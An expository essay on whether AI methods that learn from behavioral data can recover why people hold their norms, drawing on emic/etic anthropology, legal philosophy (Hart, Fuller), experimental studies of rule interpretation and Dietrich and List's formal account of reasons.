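# Can learning from observed behavior recover the reasons people hold their norms?

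## What do insiders and outsiders each know about a norm?

An emic account describes a practice in the terms and distinctions that its participants use and accept. An etic account describes the same practice in an outside observer's terms, and observers test it against what they can see, count and compare across societies. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s. Anthropologists adopted them in the 1960s and argued about them until about 1990.

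Outsiders can observe only part of a norm, a shared standard of what one should do in a kind of situation. A visitor can see that people take off their shoes at the door, but not whether they do it to keep the floor clean or to show respect for the household. Computer scientists now write programs that infer people's values from records of their behavior, and these programs are in much the same position as the visitor. Anthropologists and legal philosophers were studying what one can learn from that position well before such programs existed.

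### From sounds to customs

Pike coined "etic" and "emic" by cutting the front off "phonetic" and "phonemic". Phonetics classifies speech sounds by how the body produces them, using one scheme for every language. Phonemics, as Mostowlansky and Rota explain in *Emic and etic* (2020), identifies which of those differences speakers of a particular language use to tell words apart. Linguists test this by swapping one sound for another in the same position and checking whether native speakers hear a different word. Replacing the r in "rip" with l gives "lip", so r and l are separate phonemes in English.

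The first p in "paper" comes with a small puff of air, which linguists call aspiration, and the second comes with much less. Phonetically these are two sounds, but English speakers hear one, and no two English words differ only in that puff. In Hindi the same difference separates *pal*, "moment", from *phal*, "fruit". A microphone would pick up the puff in both languages, but only speakers' judgments show that it distinguishes words in Hindi and not in English.

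Most English speakers have never noticed the two p's, and Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, uses the same word to show that linguists can't rely on speakers to analyze their own sound system. Linguists work it out from speakers' many small judgments of "same" and "different". So an emic account can go beyond people's own explanations and describe distinctions they draw reliably but have never put into words.

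Pike thought the same method would work for behavior in general. One of his examples is a pair of identical statements in a parliament, one meant to advance a bill and the other to delay it by using up time. The two statements need separate entries in an emic description but only one in an etic description. Pike thought researchers had to start with etic categories and expected them to gradually replace these with the participants' own, though he said that in practice they would probably never finish.

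### Who decides whether a description is correct?

Marvin Harris, an anthropologist at Columbia University, borrowed the terms "emic" and "etic" in 1964 for a purpose Pike did not share. Harris founded cultural materialism, a research program that explains customs by the practical conditions of life, such as food, work and environment. He distinguished emic from etic research by who judges the results. In emic research, according to Harris's *Cultural Materialism* (1979), the native informant is the "ultimate judge" of whether the observer's description is adequate. In etic research, observers judge their own categories by whether they lead to productive theories about why societies resemble each other or differ. Harris considered such categories acceptable even though the people under study may find them inappropriate or meaningless.

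On this view, information from local people can be etic rather than emic. In Brazil, Harris wanted to know who lived in each house. Asked "who lives here?", informants would apply the local idea of a household, which left out godchildren and servants who lived there permanently. Harris wrote instructions to include these people in the count and trained an assistant to follow them. The answers were then etic because the question used Harris's categories.

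Pike and Harris disagreed about the purpose of etic description. Pike saw it as a step toward the emic system and thought behavior was hardly worth describing without its meaning to the participants. Harris held that etic analysis leads to etic patterns, which deserve study for their own sake, and that even perfect knowledge of the rules in people's heads would not accurately predict what they do. Their deepest disagreement was about the observers' own categories. Pike regarded scientific categories as the emic categories of one more community, the scientists. Harris answered that these categories are a special kind because scientists build them to compare societies and periods, and that there could be no science of social life without this difference. The two men debated in person in 1988, before about six hundred anthropologists in Phoenix, Arizona. Mostowlansky and Rota report that the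 debate produced a list of contested issues but no agreed definition, and that anthropologists mostly lost interest soon afterward.

Harris was stricter than Pike about what observation can show. Pike had written that two units differ emically when they draw different responses from people acting within the system, which could suggest that watching the responses is enough. Harris wrote that "you cannot get inside of people's heads by observing what they do" in the ordinary course of events. In a small Brazilian town, he saw some children come to school wearing one shoe. He reasoned that children like to go barefoot, so one shoe was better than two. When he asked, the children and their parents told him that two shoes were better, but brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money. Both explanations fit what he had seen equally well, and his first one was wrong.

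### The Kerala calves

In the shoe example, an outsider goes wrong without the insiders' account. Harris's best-known case shows the opposite. He interviewed farmers in the Trivandrum district of Kerala, in southern India, about why their cattle died. As Harris recounts in *El materialismo cultural* (1985), the Spanish edition of the 1979 book, every farmer insisted that they would never deliberately shorten an animal's life by killing it or letting it starve. They all firmly endorsed the Hindu prohibition on slaughtering cattle.

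The animals' breeding histories looked different, with 67 males for every 100 females among calves up to a year old. Male calves died at about twice the rate of female calves. The 1985 book gives the rate as more than double, while Harris's textbook version of the case, *Emic, etic y ratio de sexos en el ganado vacuno*, gives it as almost double.

The farmers in Kerala knew that male calves died more often than females. They said the males were weaker and got sick more easily. When Harris asked why, some answered that the males ate less, and a few added that this was because they got only a few seconds at the mother's udder. None of them drew Harris's conclusion that farmers raise the females and let the unwanted males starve, some quickly and some slowly, because Kerala has little use for draft animals.

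To support this reading, Harris turned to Uttar Pradesh, a northern state with a different ecology and economy, where adult herds had more than 200 oxen for every 100 cows. If male calves were simply weaker than females, the imbalance should not reverse from one state to another. The argument relies mostly on this comparison, which is somewhat weaker than it looks because the Kerala figure counts calves and the Uttar Pradesh figure counts adults. Farmers could shift the adult ratio by buying oxen and selling cows, without starving any calves. Still, it is hard to explain a pattern that follows local demand for draft animals by the natural weakness of male calves.

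The farmers need not have been lying. They described a norm they held, told Harris that every calf has a right to life, and supplied most of the causal chain themselves. From the herd records alone, a researcher would conclude that these farmers value females above males, and would never learn that they claim the same right for both. If the researcher had only the interviews, he or she would hear that more males died but would probably attribute this to weakness, as the farmers did, and nothing the farmers said would connect the deaths with the demand for draft animals.

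### Winks and red lights

In Kerala both sides at least agreed that more males died, but sometimes an outsider can't even tell what happened. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined three boys who each quickly close the right eyelid. One has a twitch, another is winking to pass a secret signal to a friend, and the third is making fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement from all three, and again from the third boy if he practiced at home in front of a mirror.

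The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the example famous in a 1973 essay on thick description, a term he took from Ryle. A thin description of the scene reports that an eyelid closed, while a thick description identifies the act as a wink, a parody or a rehearsal. The thick description has to draw on a code the boys share, because closing one eye can be a wink only where a code makes it a signal. Geertz held that ethnography, the close description of a people's way of life, is thick description and therefore interpretive throughout, since the ethnographer constructs a reading of what the participants take one another to be doing. Like Pike's emic accounts, thick description draws on insiders' distinctions, but it has no test as clear as swapping an r for an l.

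Real recordings raise the same difficulty. Harris describes a videotape from a New York household in which a mother tells her eight-year-old son twelve times in 34 minutes to leave the dog alone. In roughly the same period, she tells him thirteen times to turn down the radio or leave it alone. The tape doesn't establish whether the household has a rule against bothering the dog. The mother could have moved the dog to another room but didn't. Harris suggests that perhaps she wanted only to show disapproval, or even to punish herself by making requests she knew her son would ignore. The boy may have thought she wasn't serious, or he may have thought she was and rejected her authority. Across the households in the study, people ignored requests about one and a half times as often as they complied. Harris concluded that only questioning the people involved could show which interpretation was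 right. An observer who only counted the twenty-five reprimands from that morning would not know whether they reflected the household's norms.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related distinction about rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he describes an observer who watches a busy street and reports only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. The observer can add that drivers who don't stop tend to meet with hostility or a fine, and the predictions may be excellent. But the observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, in the way that clouds are a sign of rain, while drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticize anyone who drives through.

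Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. People take it when they accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and other people's. They criticize those who break the rule, demand conformity, and admit that such criticism is fair when they break it themselves. The observer who records only regularities has an external point of view. Hart also allowed for an observer in between, who reports that the drivers accept the rule but doesn't personally accept it. Anthropologists usually take this position.

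In Hart's account, people can accept a rule, and so take the internal point of view, without morally approving of it. They may accept it out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, an inherited attitude they have never thought about, or a wish to do as others do. So an observer could be certain that drivers treat red as a reason to stop and still not know what they think the rule is for.

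### What a norm is, and three things people call its reason

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most widely used precise definition of a social norm, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule R that applies to situations of type S. R is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

- They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
- They prefer to follow R in S, on the condition that they believe enough other people follow it, and also believe that enough other people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. (Bicchieri allows a version without the punishment, since for some people the expectation is enough.)

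Bicchieri calls a belief about what others do an empirical expectation, and a belief about what others think one should do a normative expectation. Someone might wait in line at a bakery because they believe that the others will wait and that the others think one should. If the others started pushing to the front, or if nobody minded pushing, this person would push too. People also all open umbrellas in the rain, but this is not a norm, because each would do it whatever the others did or thought.

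Bicchieri's definition of a norm relies on conditional preferences, which concern what people *would* do if their beliefs about others changed. Those beliefs may never change while an observer is watching. A norm can even exist while nobody follows it, because everyone has stopped believing that others will. The definition also doesn't mention justification, so two people can satisfy it for the same rule while disagreeing completely about why the rule is good, and a third can satisfy it with no view on the matter.

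The "reason" behind a norm can mean at least three things. The *rationale* is the consideration that members of the group take to justify the norm. The *motive* is what moves a particular person to comply on a particular occasion. The *historical cause or function* is whatever brought the norm into being, or the effect that keeps it going.

Traffic lights show how the justification for a norm, a person's motive for following it, and the history behind it can differ. Drivers asked to justify the rule will say that taking turns prevents collisions. A driver who stops at an empty crossing at three in the morning may be thinking only of the traffic camera. The signal is red because road engineers adopted the color from the railways, but few drivers know this, and it doesn't justify the rule.

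Rationale, motive and function are harder to separate in Kerala. The farmers' stated rationale for not killing cattle was that every calf has a right to life. A given farmer may have complied out of that conviction, religious duty, or worry about the neighbors, and Harris's account doesn't establish which. As for function, Harris argued elsewhere that the ban on slaughter lasts because living cattle pull plows and supply milk and dung. The weak demand for draft animals is not a rationale, motive or function of the norm. It explains why male calves die, and so why farmers depart from the norm they professed, rather than why they hold it.

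Rationale, function and motive also call for different evidence. Members of the group are the ultimate judges, in Harris's sense, of a norm's rationale, though they may disagree among themselves. Function is an etic matter that researchers settle by comparing societies, and members may not know what it is. Motives are difficult to establish because they belong to individuals, who sometimes misreport them.

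### What learning programs start from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses observed behavior to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. It searches for numbers that would make the behavior a sensible way to collect reward, usually assuming that the person acts at least roughly well by their own standards.

Norm learning means inferring which actions a group requires, permits or forbids in which situations. The evidence is what people do and the sanctions (penalties or signs of disapproval) that follow when someone acts differently.

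Preference modeling fits a model to people's choices between options, such as two chatbot answers. The model then scores new options by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train language models toward the answers people would pick.

All three begin from behavioral data, which are records of what people do, choose or punish, without their explanations. Before learning starts, a designer divides the behavior into units by deciding what counts as a state or an action. The designer also decides which features, or properties of a situation, the program can represent and attach value to. The people whose behavior is recorded don't normally review these decisions. The record is etic by Harris's test because the observer's categories frame it. If the designer's list includes "right eyelid closes" but nothing about signals or codes, the program cannot represent a wink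 as a signal, however many examples it is given.

Preference data records which of two answers a person chose, but not the distinction that produced the choice. The person is responding to a question, and judging a pair of answers resembles judging the linguist's swap of r for l. But the developer chose the pair and wrote the question, just as Harris decided in advance who would count as living in a house. A preference model usually starts out as a language model trained on text in which people explain themselves at length, so it may well represent many possible reasons for a choice. The recorded choice does not show which of them the person had in mind.

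A learner that starts from an outsider's (etic) description may still learn what insiders know. Linguists start with a list of sounds that any trained listener could write down, and work out the system of contrasts that speakers know implicitly. They do this by returning to the speakers with pairs of words chosen to test one hypothesis against another. Some researchers have proposed using ethnography, the anthropologist's version of this method, for AI. A program that works from a fixed record of behavior cannot ask people these follow-up questions.

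## Why does the reason matter when a new case arises?

In an invented example, visitors to a house take off their shoes at the door. An observer has recorded several hundred visits without an exception, and nobody has explained the custom. The household may want to keep dirt out, may think that taking off one's shoes shows respect for the home, or may have a soft pine floor that dents under hard soles. Every recorded visitor arrived in ordinary street shoes. Wearing those inside is forbidden under all three rationales, so the rationales lead to the same verdict (a judgment that an action is permitted or forbidden, without the reason for it).

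Then four visitors arrive who are unlike anyone in the record. One is wearing brand-new shoes that have never touched the street. Another has walked through mud barefoot. Someone else has pulled disposable plastic overshoes over a pair of street shoes, and a paramedic is in a hurry to reach a patient upstairs. Here is what the household would ask of each visitor if it held only one of the rationales:

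| Visitor | Keep dirt out | Show respect for the home | Protect a soft floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brand-new shoes | Keep them on; the soles are clean | Take them off | Take them off; new soles dent wood too |
| Muddy bare feet | Wash them first | Wash them first; tracking in mud is rude | Come in; bare feet leave no dents |
| Disposable overshoes | Come in | Take off the shoes underneath | Take off the shoes; thin plastic is no cushion |
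| Paramedic in a hurry | Come in; someone can mop later | Come in; nobody will feel insulted | Come in; a life matters more than a dent |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, a household that cares about respect might accept overshoes as a polite gesture. But the new shoes distinguish a household that worries about dirt from the other two, and the muddy feet distinguish one that worries about its floor.

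The paramedic's visit doesn't distinguish the households, because saving a life outweighs concerns about dirt, manners or dents. Suppose instead that the visitor is a plumber who has come to fix a dripping tap and would rather not unlace heavy boots. Whether the boots should come off depends on how much the household cares about its floor compared with the plumber's convenience, and knowing the household's reason isn't enough to settle that. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate such weights as numbers.

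All of these visits are novel cases, meaning situations unlike those in the data. A program that had learned only "no shoes indoors" would keep the paramedic at the door and let in the visitor with muddy feet, as would a person who followed the rule to the letter. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such a person has misunderstood the rule or applied it correctly with a bad result.

### Vehicles in the park

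The best-known version of this disagreement is the 1958 exchange between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida recount in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020). Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. People could argue about whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars count as vehicles, but an ordinary car clearly does. Hart thought one could know the rule forbids cars without asking what it is for.

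Fuller answered with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, yet Fuller thought it obvious that the rule doesn't forbid it. If the rule is meant to keep people in the park safe, there is no reason to apply it to a truck on a pedestal, which endangers no one. Fuller thought people rely on the rule's purpose even in Hart's easy case of an ordinary car, which is forbidden because it endangers people.

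Fuller used "purpose" to mean the good a rule is meant to do, rather than what the lawmakers had in mind. An interpreter has to work out what that good is, and Fuller considered this a moral question. So a purpose in this sense is not quite the same as a rationale, because an interpreter might settle on one that few members of the group had thought of.

Hart and Fuller disagreed mainly about the nature of law. Hart held that one can establish what the law is without moral judgment, and Fuller denied it. But they also seem to expect different judgments from ordinary people. If Hart is right, people should say that a visitor in brand-new shoes broke a no-shoes rule and that a barefoot visitor with muddy feet didn't. If Fuller is right, they should say the reverse when the rule is there to keep the floor clean.

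### Did they break the rule?

Struchiner and colleagues tested this with nearly the same cases. They told 200 volunteers about four rules, including Hart's and a "no shoes" sign that a man puts up to keep his apartment clean. For each rule, a volunteer read about one person and decided whether that person had broken it. The researchers varied whether the person violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither.

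When someone violated both the wording and the purpose of a rule, people said that person had broken the rule about 93% of the time, compared with 4% when someone violated neither. The figure was 62% when someone violated only the wording, like the friend in brand-new shoes, and 22% when someone violated only the purpose, like the friend with muddy feet. So both mattered, but the wording mattered more. The one rule that didn't fit this pattern was "no vehicles in the park", apparently because most volunteers did not think the researchers' toy car was a vehicle.

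An earlier study in the same series used a restaurant that bans dogs so that they won't bother the customers. Each of the 272 volunteers judged four of eight cases. Almost everyone who read about a badly behaved dog said that its owner broke the rule, while only 7% said so about a goldfish. For a well-behaved dog that sat in a purse and looked like a toy, 90% said that the owner broke the rule, but only 48% said so for a well-behaved guide dog. People rated these two animals about equally on whether they were dogs and on whether they bothered other customers, so neither the rule's wording nor its stated purpose can explain the 42-point gap. People probably considered something that the restaurant owner never mentioned, such as a blind customer's need for the dog or the exception that many real restaurants make. Even a learner that knew both the rule and its official purpose would have mispredicted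 about half of these people's judgments of the guide dog case.

The stronger influence of a rule's wording on people's judgments also depended on what else the researchers asked. In the last study, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule, and some of them also rated whether that person was morally to blame. Without the question about blame, harmless acts that violated the wording scored 3.46, almost the same as the 3.54 for harmful acts that the wording missed. With it, the harmless acts rose to 4.58 while the harmful ones stayed at 3.45. People seem more willing to say that someone broke a rule when they can also say that the person did nothing morally wrong.

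This may be because purpose is part of what people mean by a rule, or because they mean only the wording but hesitate to accuse someone who is blameless. Struchiner and colleagues say that their results fit both explanations. Adding one question to the form can change the verdict on the same act, which matters to anyone collecting verdicts to train a program.

Both wording and purpose again affected people's answers when Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested new cases in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They were comparing people with language models and needed cases that no model could have seen in training, so they wrote new versions of four rules, including the ones about shoes, dogs and vehicles. They had 115 people judge either the old or the new cases. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, which the researchers had not expected. This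 small difference suggests that the 62% and 22% above depend on the particular stories, and that people don't give wording and purpose fixed relative weights.

### Was it all right to break it?

Whether someone broke a rule is a different question from whether what they did was all right. One can agree with Hart that a paramedic in boots has broken the no-shoes rule and still let her in. A program that has to act needs to answer the second question, and the purpose of a rule seems to matter more for that question than for the first.

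Cutting in line is a convenient example because nearly everybody knows the rule and accepts some exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. Across all the scenarios, there were 25 reasons for cutting. At the deli, for example, a customer eating soup has dropped a spoon and needs a new one, another wants to buy a second soda, and a diabetic urgently needs sugar. Participants judged whether cutting was acceptable and estimated how it would affect the person cutting, people at various points in the line, and everyone in the line combined. They also estimated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation cut in line.

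The answers to this last question correlated most closely with the verdicts. This makes sense, because the line would hardly slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon could walk up and ask for another, but there would soon be no line if everyone who wanted a soda could do the same. How much the person cutting stood to gain made no clear difference. But these are correlations, and a question about how much worse off people would be is partly a question about harm, so the result doesn't prove that participants silently asked themselves "what if everyone did this?"

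Awad and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that people follow a rule with a built-in exception: you may cut if you don't want what the line is for. This rule would let the soup eater cut but make the diabetic wait. The researchers reject it because a simple rule should have produced near-unanimous answers, but acceptance varied by degrees from case to case. That variation doesn't rule out simple rules, because a crowd in which each person follows a slightly different one would also produce graded percentages.

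*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a further study of 403 people, with scenarios designed around the purpose of the line. The scenarios vary how long the person would hold up the others, how badly off he or she would be without cutting, and whether cutting would defeat the function of the line. To judge whether it would, the designers considered whether the person wanted the main service and had already waited for it. Someone who returns for a spoon has waited once and isn't taking anybody's turn. An observer who had only seen people join at the back couldn't know that this matters.

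### Would the neighbor agree?

People can also work out an exception to a rule without looking for its purpose. They can imagine negotiating with everyone affected, and break the rule only if those people would have agreed. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) call this virtual bargaining in *When rules are over-ruled*.

To test the idea, the researchers used a situation so odd that nobody could have a ready-made answer. A rich stranger comes to Hank's door and offers him money to do one of ten kinds of damage to a neighbor's property, such as painting the mailbox blue, pouring bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. The offer varied between participants from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead. Of the 360 participants, more accepted the deal when the stranger offered more money, and fewer accepted it when the damage was a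 kind for which a separate group of 100 people had demanded more compensation.

That pattern fits virtual bargaining, but it would also appear if people added up gains and losses. So another study gave 163 people more options. Hank could now earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger called Steve. Hank had also read in the newspaper about Carol, whose house somebody had repainted by accident. If people only wanted the money to do the most good, they would have told Hank to take it and give it to charity, but only 1.8% did. If they felt sorry for anyone with an unwanted paint job, they would have chosen Carol as often as Steve. Nobody chose to share the money with Carol alone, but 42.3% wanted Hank to accept it and share it with Steve alone, whose permission he would have needed.

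In a later version, the neighbor was either reasonable and would probably agree, or unreasonable and would refuse even a good deal. More people told Hank to paint the house and share the money when the neighbor was reasonable. The difference was borderline in a first run with 145 people and very clear in a second run with 582.

In the first study, however, 59.7% of people rejected every offer they saw, and 41.7% of those who read about Steve thought that Hank should send the stranger away. Levine and colleagues point out that these people may have had different reasons. Some may think that rules should be followed without exception. Others may have imagined the negotiation and concluded that the neighbor would be furious, in which case they were bargaining too. To find out, the researchers suggest telling them that the neighbor would gladly accept but is out of town and can't be reached.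 Only those who had expected the neighbor to be furious should then change their answer.

### When the wording decides

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, ran studies with 5,794 people in total, including a survey in 15 countries. Most people relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit when they decided who had violated it. The size of this difference varied a great deal between countries, because moral judgments of the act had more influence in some places than in others.

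Legal experts stuck to the letter of the rule more than laypeople did. Struchiner and colleagues had found almost no such difference, but their legally trained volunteers were mostly students.

The same team also looked for a cause by having pairs of people play a game in which they could not talk to each other and had an incentive to give matching answers. This made the players follow the rule's literal meaning more closely. Each player has to guess what the other will say, and the words of the rule are the one thing both can be sure they share.

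Suppose four housemates all want visitors to take off their shoes but disagree about why, and whoever is nearest opens the door. If each applies their own reason, a guest in brand-new shoes may keep them on one day and have to take them off the next. If they all apply the rule "no shoes" instead, the guest gets the same answer every day. The housemates will sometimes make guests remove clean shoes and let in guests with muddy feet, but they won't first have to agree on a reason, such as showing respect or protecting the pine floors.

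The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, whom Struchiner and colleagues quote, likewise argue that even a society of angels would need fixed rules if the angels meant well but didn't always know what was right. Following the words of a rule is also quicker than weighing every consequence, and it can lead to fewer mistakes when people weigh consequences badly.

A rule's rationale is a good guide to a new case when the people involved agree on it, when an exception affects only a few of them, and when others could do the same without ruining the practice. The case of the spoon at the deli meets all three conditions. The rule's wording is a better guide when many people have to reach the same answer without talking, or when they disagree about what the rule is for. In an emergency, neither matters much to most people, who accepted damage to the neighbor's property when the life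 of Hank's son was at stake.

But an observer can play safe by following a rule's wording only if the rule has been put into words. John's apartment had a sign on the door, and the researchers told every participant what it was for. The invented household has never written its rule down. "No shoes" is the observer's summary of what visitors did, and "no outdoor shoes" or "no hard soles" would fit the same several hundred visits just as well. The guest in brand-new sneakers with soft soles breaks only the "no shoes" version.

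## Can different reasons require exactly the same behavior?

A guest in brand-new sneakers is enough to show whether a household bans all shoes or only outdoor shoes. But two households could have different reasons and still treat every possible guest the same way. Then no visit would show an observer which household had which reason.

Moral theories can require the same behavior for different reasons. Utilitarians judge an act by how much welfare it produces, while followers of Kant ask whether it treats people merely as a means. They often reach the same verdict, and some philosophers think that suitable versions of the two theories would agree about every act. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, used the mathematics of rational choice to work out what can be inferred from moral verdicts about the reasons behind them.

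### From reasons to verdicts

Dietrich and List define a context K as a situation in which someone has to choose, and write [K] for the set of options available in it. A rightness function R takes a context and returns R(K), the set of permissible options. This set may contain every available option, only one, or none. If it contains none, the person faces a moral dilemma. The function records which options a theory permits in every context, but not the theory's reasons for permitting them.

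Dietrich and List represent reasons using properties that an option has in a context, and they distinguish three kinds. On a restaurant menu, "vegetarian" is an option property, because a dish that is vegetarian on one menu is vegetarian on any other. "Offers at least two dishes" is a context property, because it describes the menu regardless of the dish. "Has the most calories" is a relational property, because a lasagna may have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

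A reasons structure consists of two parts:

- A relevance function N gives, for each context K, the set N(K) of properties that matter there.
- A weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties. S ⊵ T means that S outweighs T or ties with it.

To reach a verdict, one takes each option x and keeps only those of its properties that matter in the context. Call this set N(x, K). An option is permissible if its set outweighs or ties with the set of every available option:

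R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

For a utilitarian, the only properties that matter are of the form "the total welfare is w", and a higher w outweighs a lower one. If one act leads to a total of 15 and the only alternative leads to 10, only the first is permissible. Someone who cares about rights could instead list the rights each option would violate and let a shorter list outweigh a longer one.

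A learner has to work backward from verdicts to the reasons that produce them. Dietrich and List show that the answer is often not unique, because several reasons structures can produce the same rightness function.

### The biggest piece of cake

However, verdicts do rule out some explanations. Dietrich and List analyze an example that the economist Amartya Sen gave in 1993, in which it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a polite guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium one is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one.

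Suppose an observer tries to explain this by ranking the pieces, so that a guest may take any piece that ranks at least as high as everything else on the table. The guest may take the medium piece when all three are there, so it must rank at least as high as the small one. But the guest may not take it when only those two are left, so it must not rank at least as high as the small one. No ranking can meet both conditions, and giving each piece a score and telling the guest to take the highest-scoring one fails for the same reason.

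Dietrich and List adapt a test from the economist Marcel Richter that determines exactly when a ranking exists. The test requires an option x in a context K to be permissible there if, for every option y available in K, x is permissible in some context where y is also available. The cake verdicts fail this test because the medium piece is permissible at the full table, where the small piece is also available, but not when those two pieces are the only options.

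A reasons structure can account for the guest's choices of cake with a single property. A piece is "polite" if there is a bigger one on the table. This is the only property that ever matters, and having it outweighs not having it. With three pieces on the table, the medium and small ones are polite. Without the big piece, only the small one is. If a single piece remains, it isn't polite, but the guest may eat it because no other piece outranks it.

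One could rescue the ranking by describing the options in more detail, so that "the medium piece when a bigger one is there" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" count as different options. Dietrich and List object to including an option's whole context in its description. Every option would then occur only once, and a ranking could reproduce any set of verdicts, but it would only restate them.

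### Which differences show up in verdicts?

Dietrich and List prove that any theory in which what matters varies with the context has the same verdicts as some theory in which what matters is constant. Take ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. In one version, Ana's welfare matters when Ana chooses and Ben's welfare matters when Ben chooses. In another, the same thing always matters, namely the chooser's own welfare. Each of them would act the same way under either version. Likewise, an observer who knew only a community's verdicts could not tell whether it cares about different things at weddings and funerals or always cares about what suits the occasion.

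Consequentialism is different. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only option properties matter in it, and the cake example has no such counterpart as long as the descriptions of the pieces stay the same and nobody brings in artificial properties. They check six features of theories in this way:

| Feature of a theory | Can a theory with this feature match the verdicts of any reasons structure? |
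| --- | --- |
| The same properties matter in every context | Yes |
| Only option properties matter (consequentialism) | No |
| What matters does not depend on who is choosing | Yes, if this means one list of properties for everyone; no, if the list must also leave out properties like "the chooser's own welfare" |
| Each option has exactly one relevant property | Only with artificially combined properties |
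| A property counts the same way whatever other properties accompany it | Only with artificially combined properties |
| The weighing relation behaves like "at least as good as" | Not always, but perhaps for most plausible theories |

These answers all depend on a fixed list of admissible properties, meaning properties that could conceivably matter. If the list had no limit, it could include a property such as "being the medium piece on this particular table" for every piece and every table. A reasons structure could then produce any pattern of verdicts, and observing verdicts would rule out nothing.

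Even a modest extension can make different reasons require the same behavior. Suppose that when the big piece is on the table, all that matters is not taking it, and when it is absent, all that matters is not taking the medium piece. This patchwork uses only option properties, so it counts as consequentialist. There are seven ways to put one or more of the three pieces on a table, and the patchwork gives the same verdict as politeness on all seven. To exclude such substitutes, Dietrich and List have to assume that the list of admissible properties is not so artificially rich.

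A list that is too short causes the opposite problem, as another example from Dietrich and List shows. The options are to cure one young person of a terminal illness, to save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or to save several billion people from a very slight one. Someone might choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but still choose the one over the billions. These choices look circular. Dietrich and List remove the circularity by adding a relational property, "disrespectful". Roughly, an option has this property if someone loses far more under it than anybody would under any alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only if the dying person could have been saved instead. An observer without this property on the list might conclude that the person was inconsistent.

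A designer who chooses a learner's features is drawing up such a list, and can't tell from the verdicts alone whether it is the right one.

### Rules that agree so far

The possible reasons for the no-shoes rule all fit the recorded visits but had different implications for new guests. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke gave what is probably the best-known example of this problem. In his example, someone who has done a lot of addition, but never with a number as large as 57, works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit quus as well as plus, but under quus the answer to the new problem should have been 5.

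The number 57 is only an example. Everyone has added finitely many numbers, so for each person there is some number larger than any they have added. Saying "I learned to add by counting" doesn't help, because the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Pointing out that the person would have answered 125 all along doesn't help either, because people would also get some sums wrong, so what they would answer can differ from what their rule requires.

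Kripke's skeptic concludes that no fact about the person, even in their own mind, makes plus the rule they meant. Philosophers still argue about this conclusion. A learner with only behavioral data faces a more ordinary difficulty. It can tell plus from quus by observing one answer to 68 + 57, but another function will still match addition up to some larger number and then differ from it.

*The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (Baumann, 2025) compares moral theories with scientific ones, which can also give incompatible explanations of the same evidence. In the chapter *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. Underdetermination is *transient* if some further case could separate the rival theories, and *permanent* if no possible case could. Transient underdetermination may recur, because people can think of new rivals as fast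 as new cases eliminate old ones.

Limiting the admissible properties rules out quus, since hardly anyone would seriously think "is smaller than 57" matters when adding numbers. It helps much less in identifying why the household has its no-shoes rule, because clean floors, respect and soft pine are all ordinary things to care about, and a reasonable list would have to include all three.

### Theories that agree everywhere

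Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) makes the most detailed argument that rival moral theories agree about all possible cases. Parfit argues that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism lead to the same principles. In his view, the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them (consequentialism) are also the ones that everyone could rationally want to be universal laws (Kantian ethics) and the ones that nobody could reasonably reject (contractualism).

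According to Baumann's *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018), Parfit wanted to defend the existence of moral truths against the objection that people disagree too deeply about morality. But if Parfit is right, we have three incompatible explanations of why acts are wrong. No case, real or imagined, could help us decide between them because, as Baumann points out, all the verdicts follow from the shared principles.

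Many philosophers reject parts of Parfit's argument, which also covers only particular versions of the three theories. Parfit's preferred consequentialism evaluates principles by their results, whereas the version usually seen as most opposed to Kant evaluates single acts by theirs.

Other philosophers have looked for a general way to turn non-consequentialist theories into consequentialist ones. In 1993, Jamie Dreier suggested counting whatever the original theory considers relevant as part of an act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist version treats a broken promise as a bad outcome.

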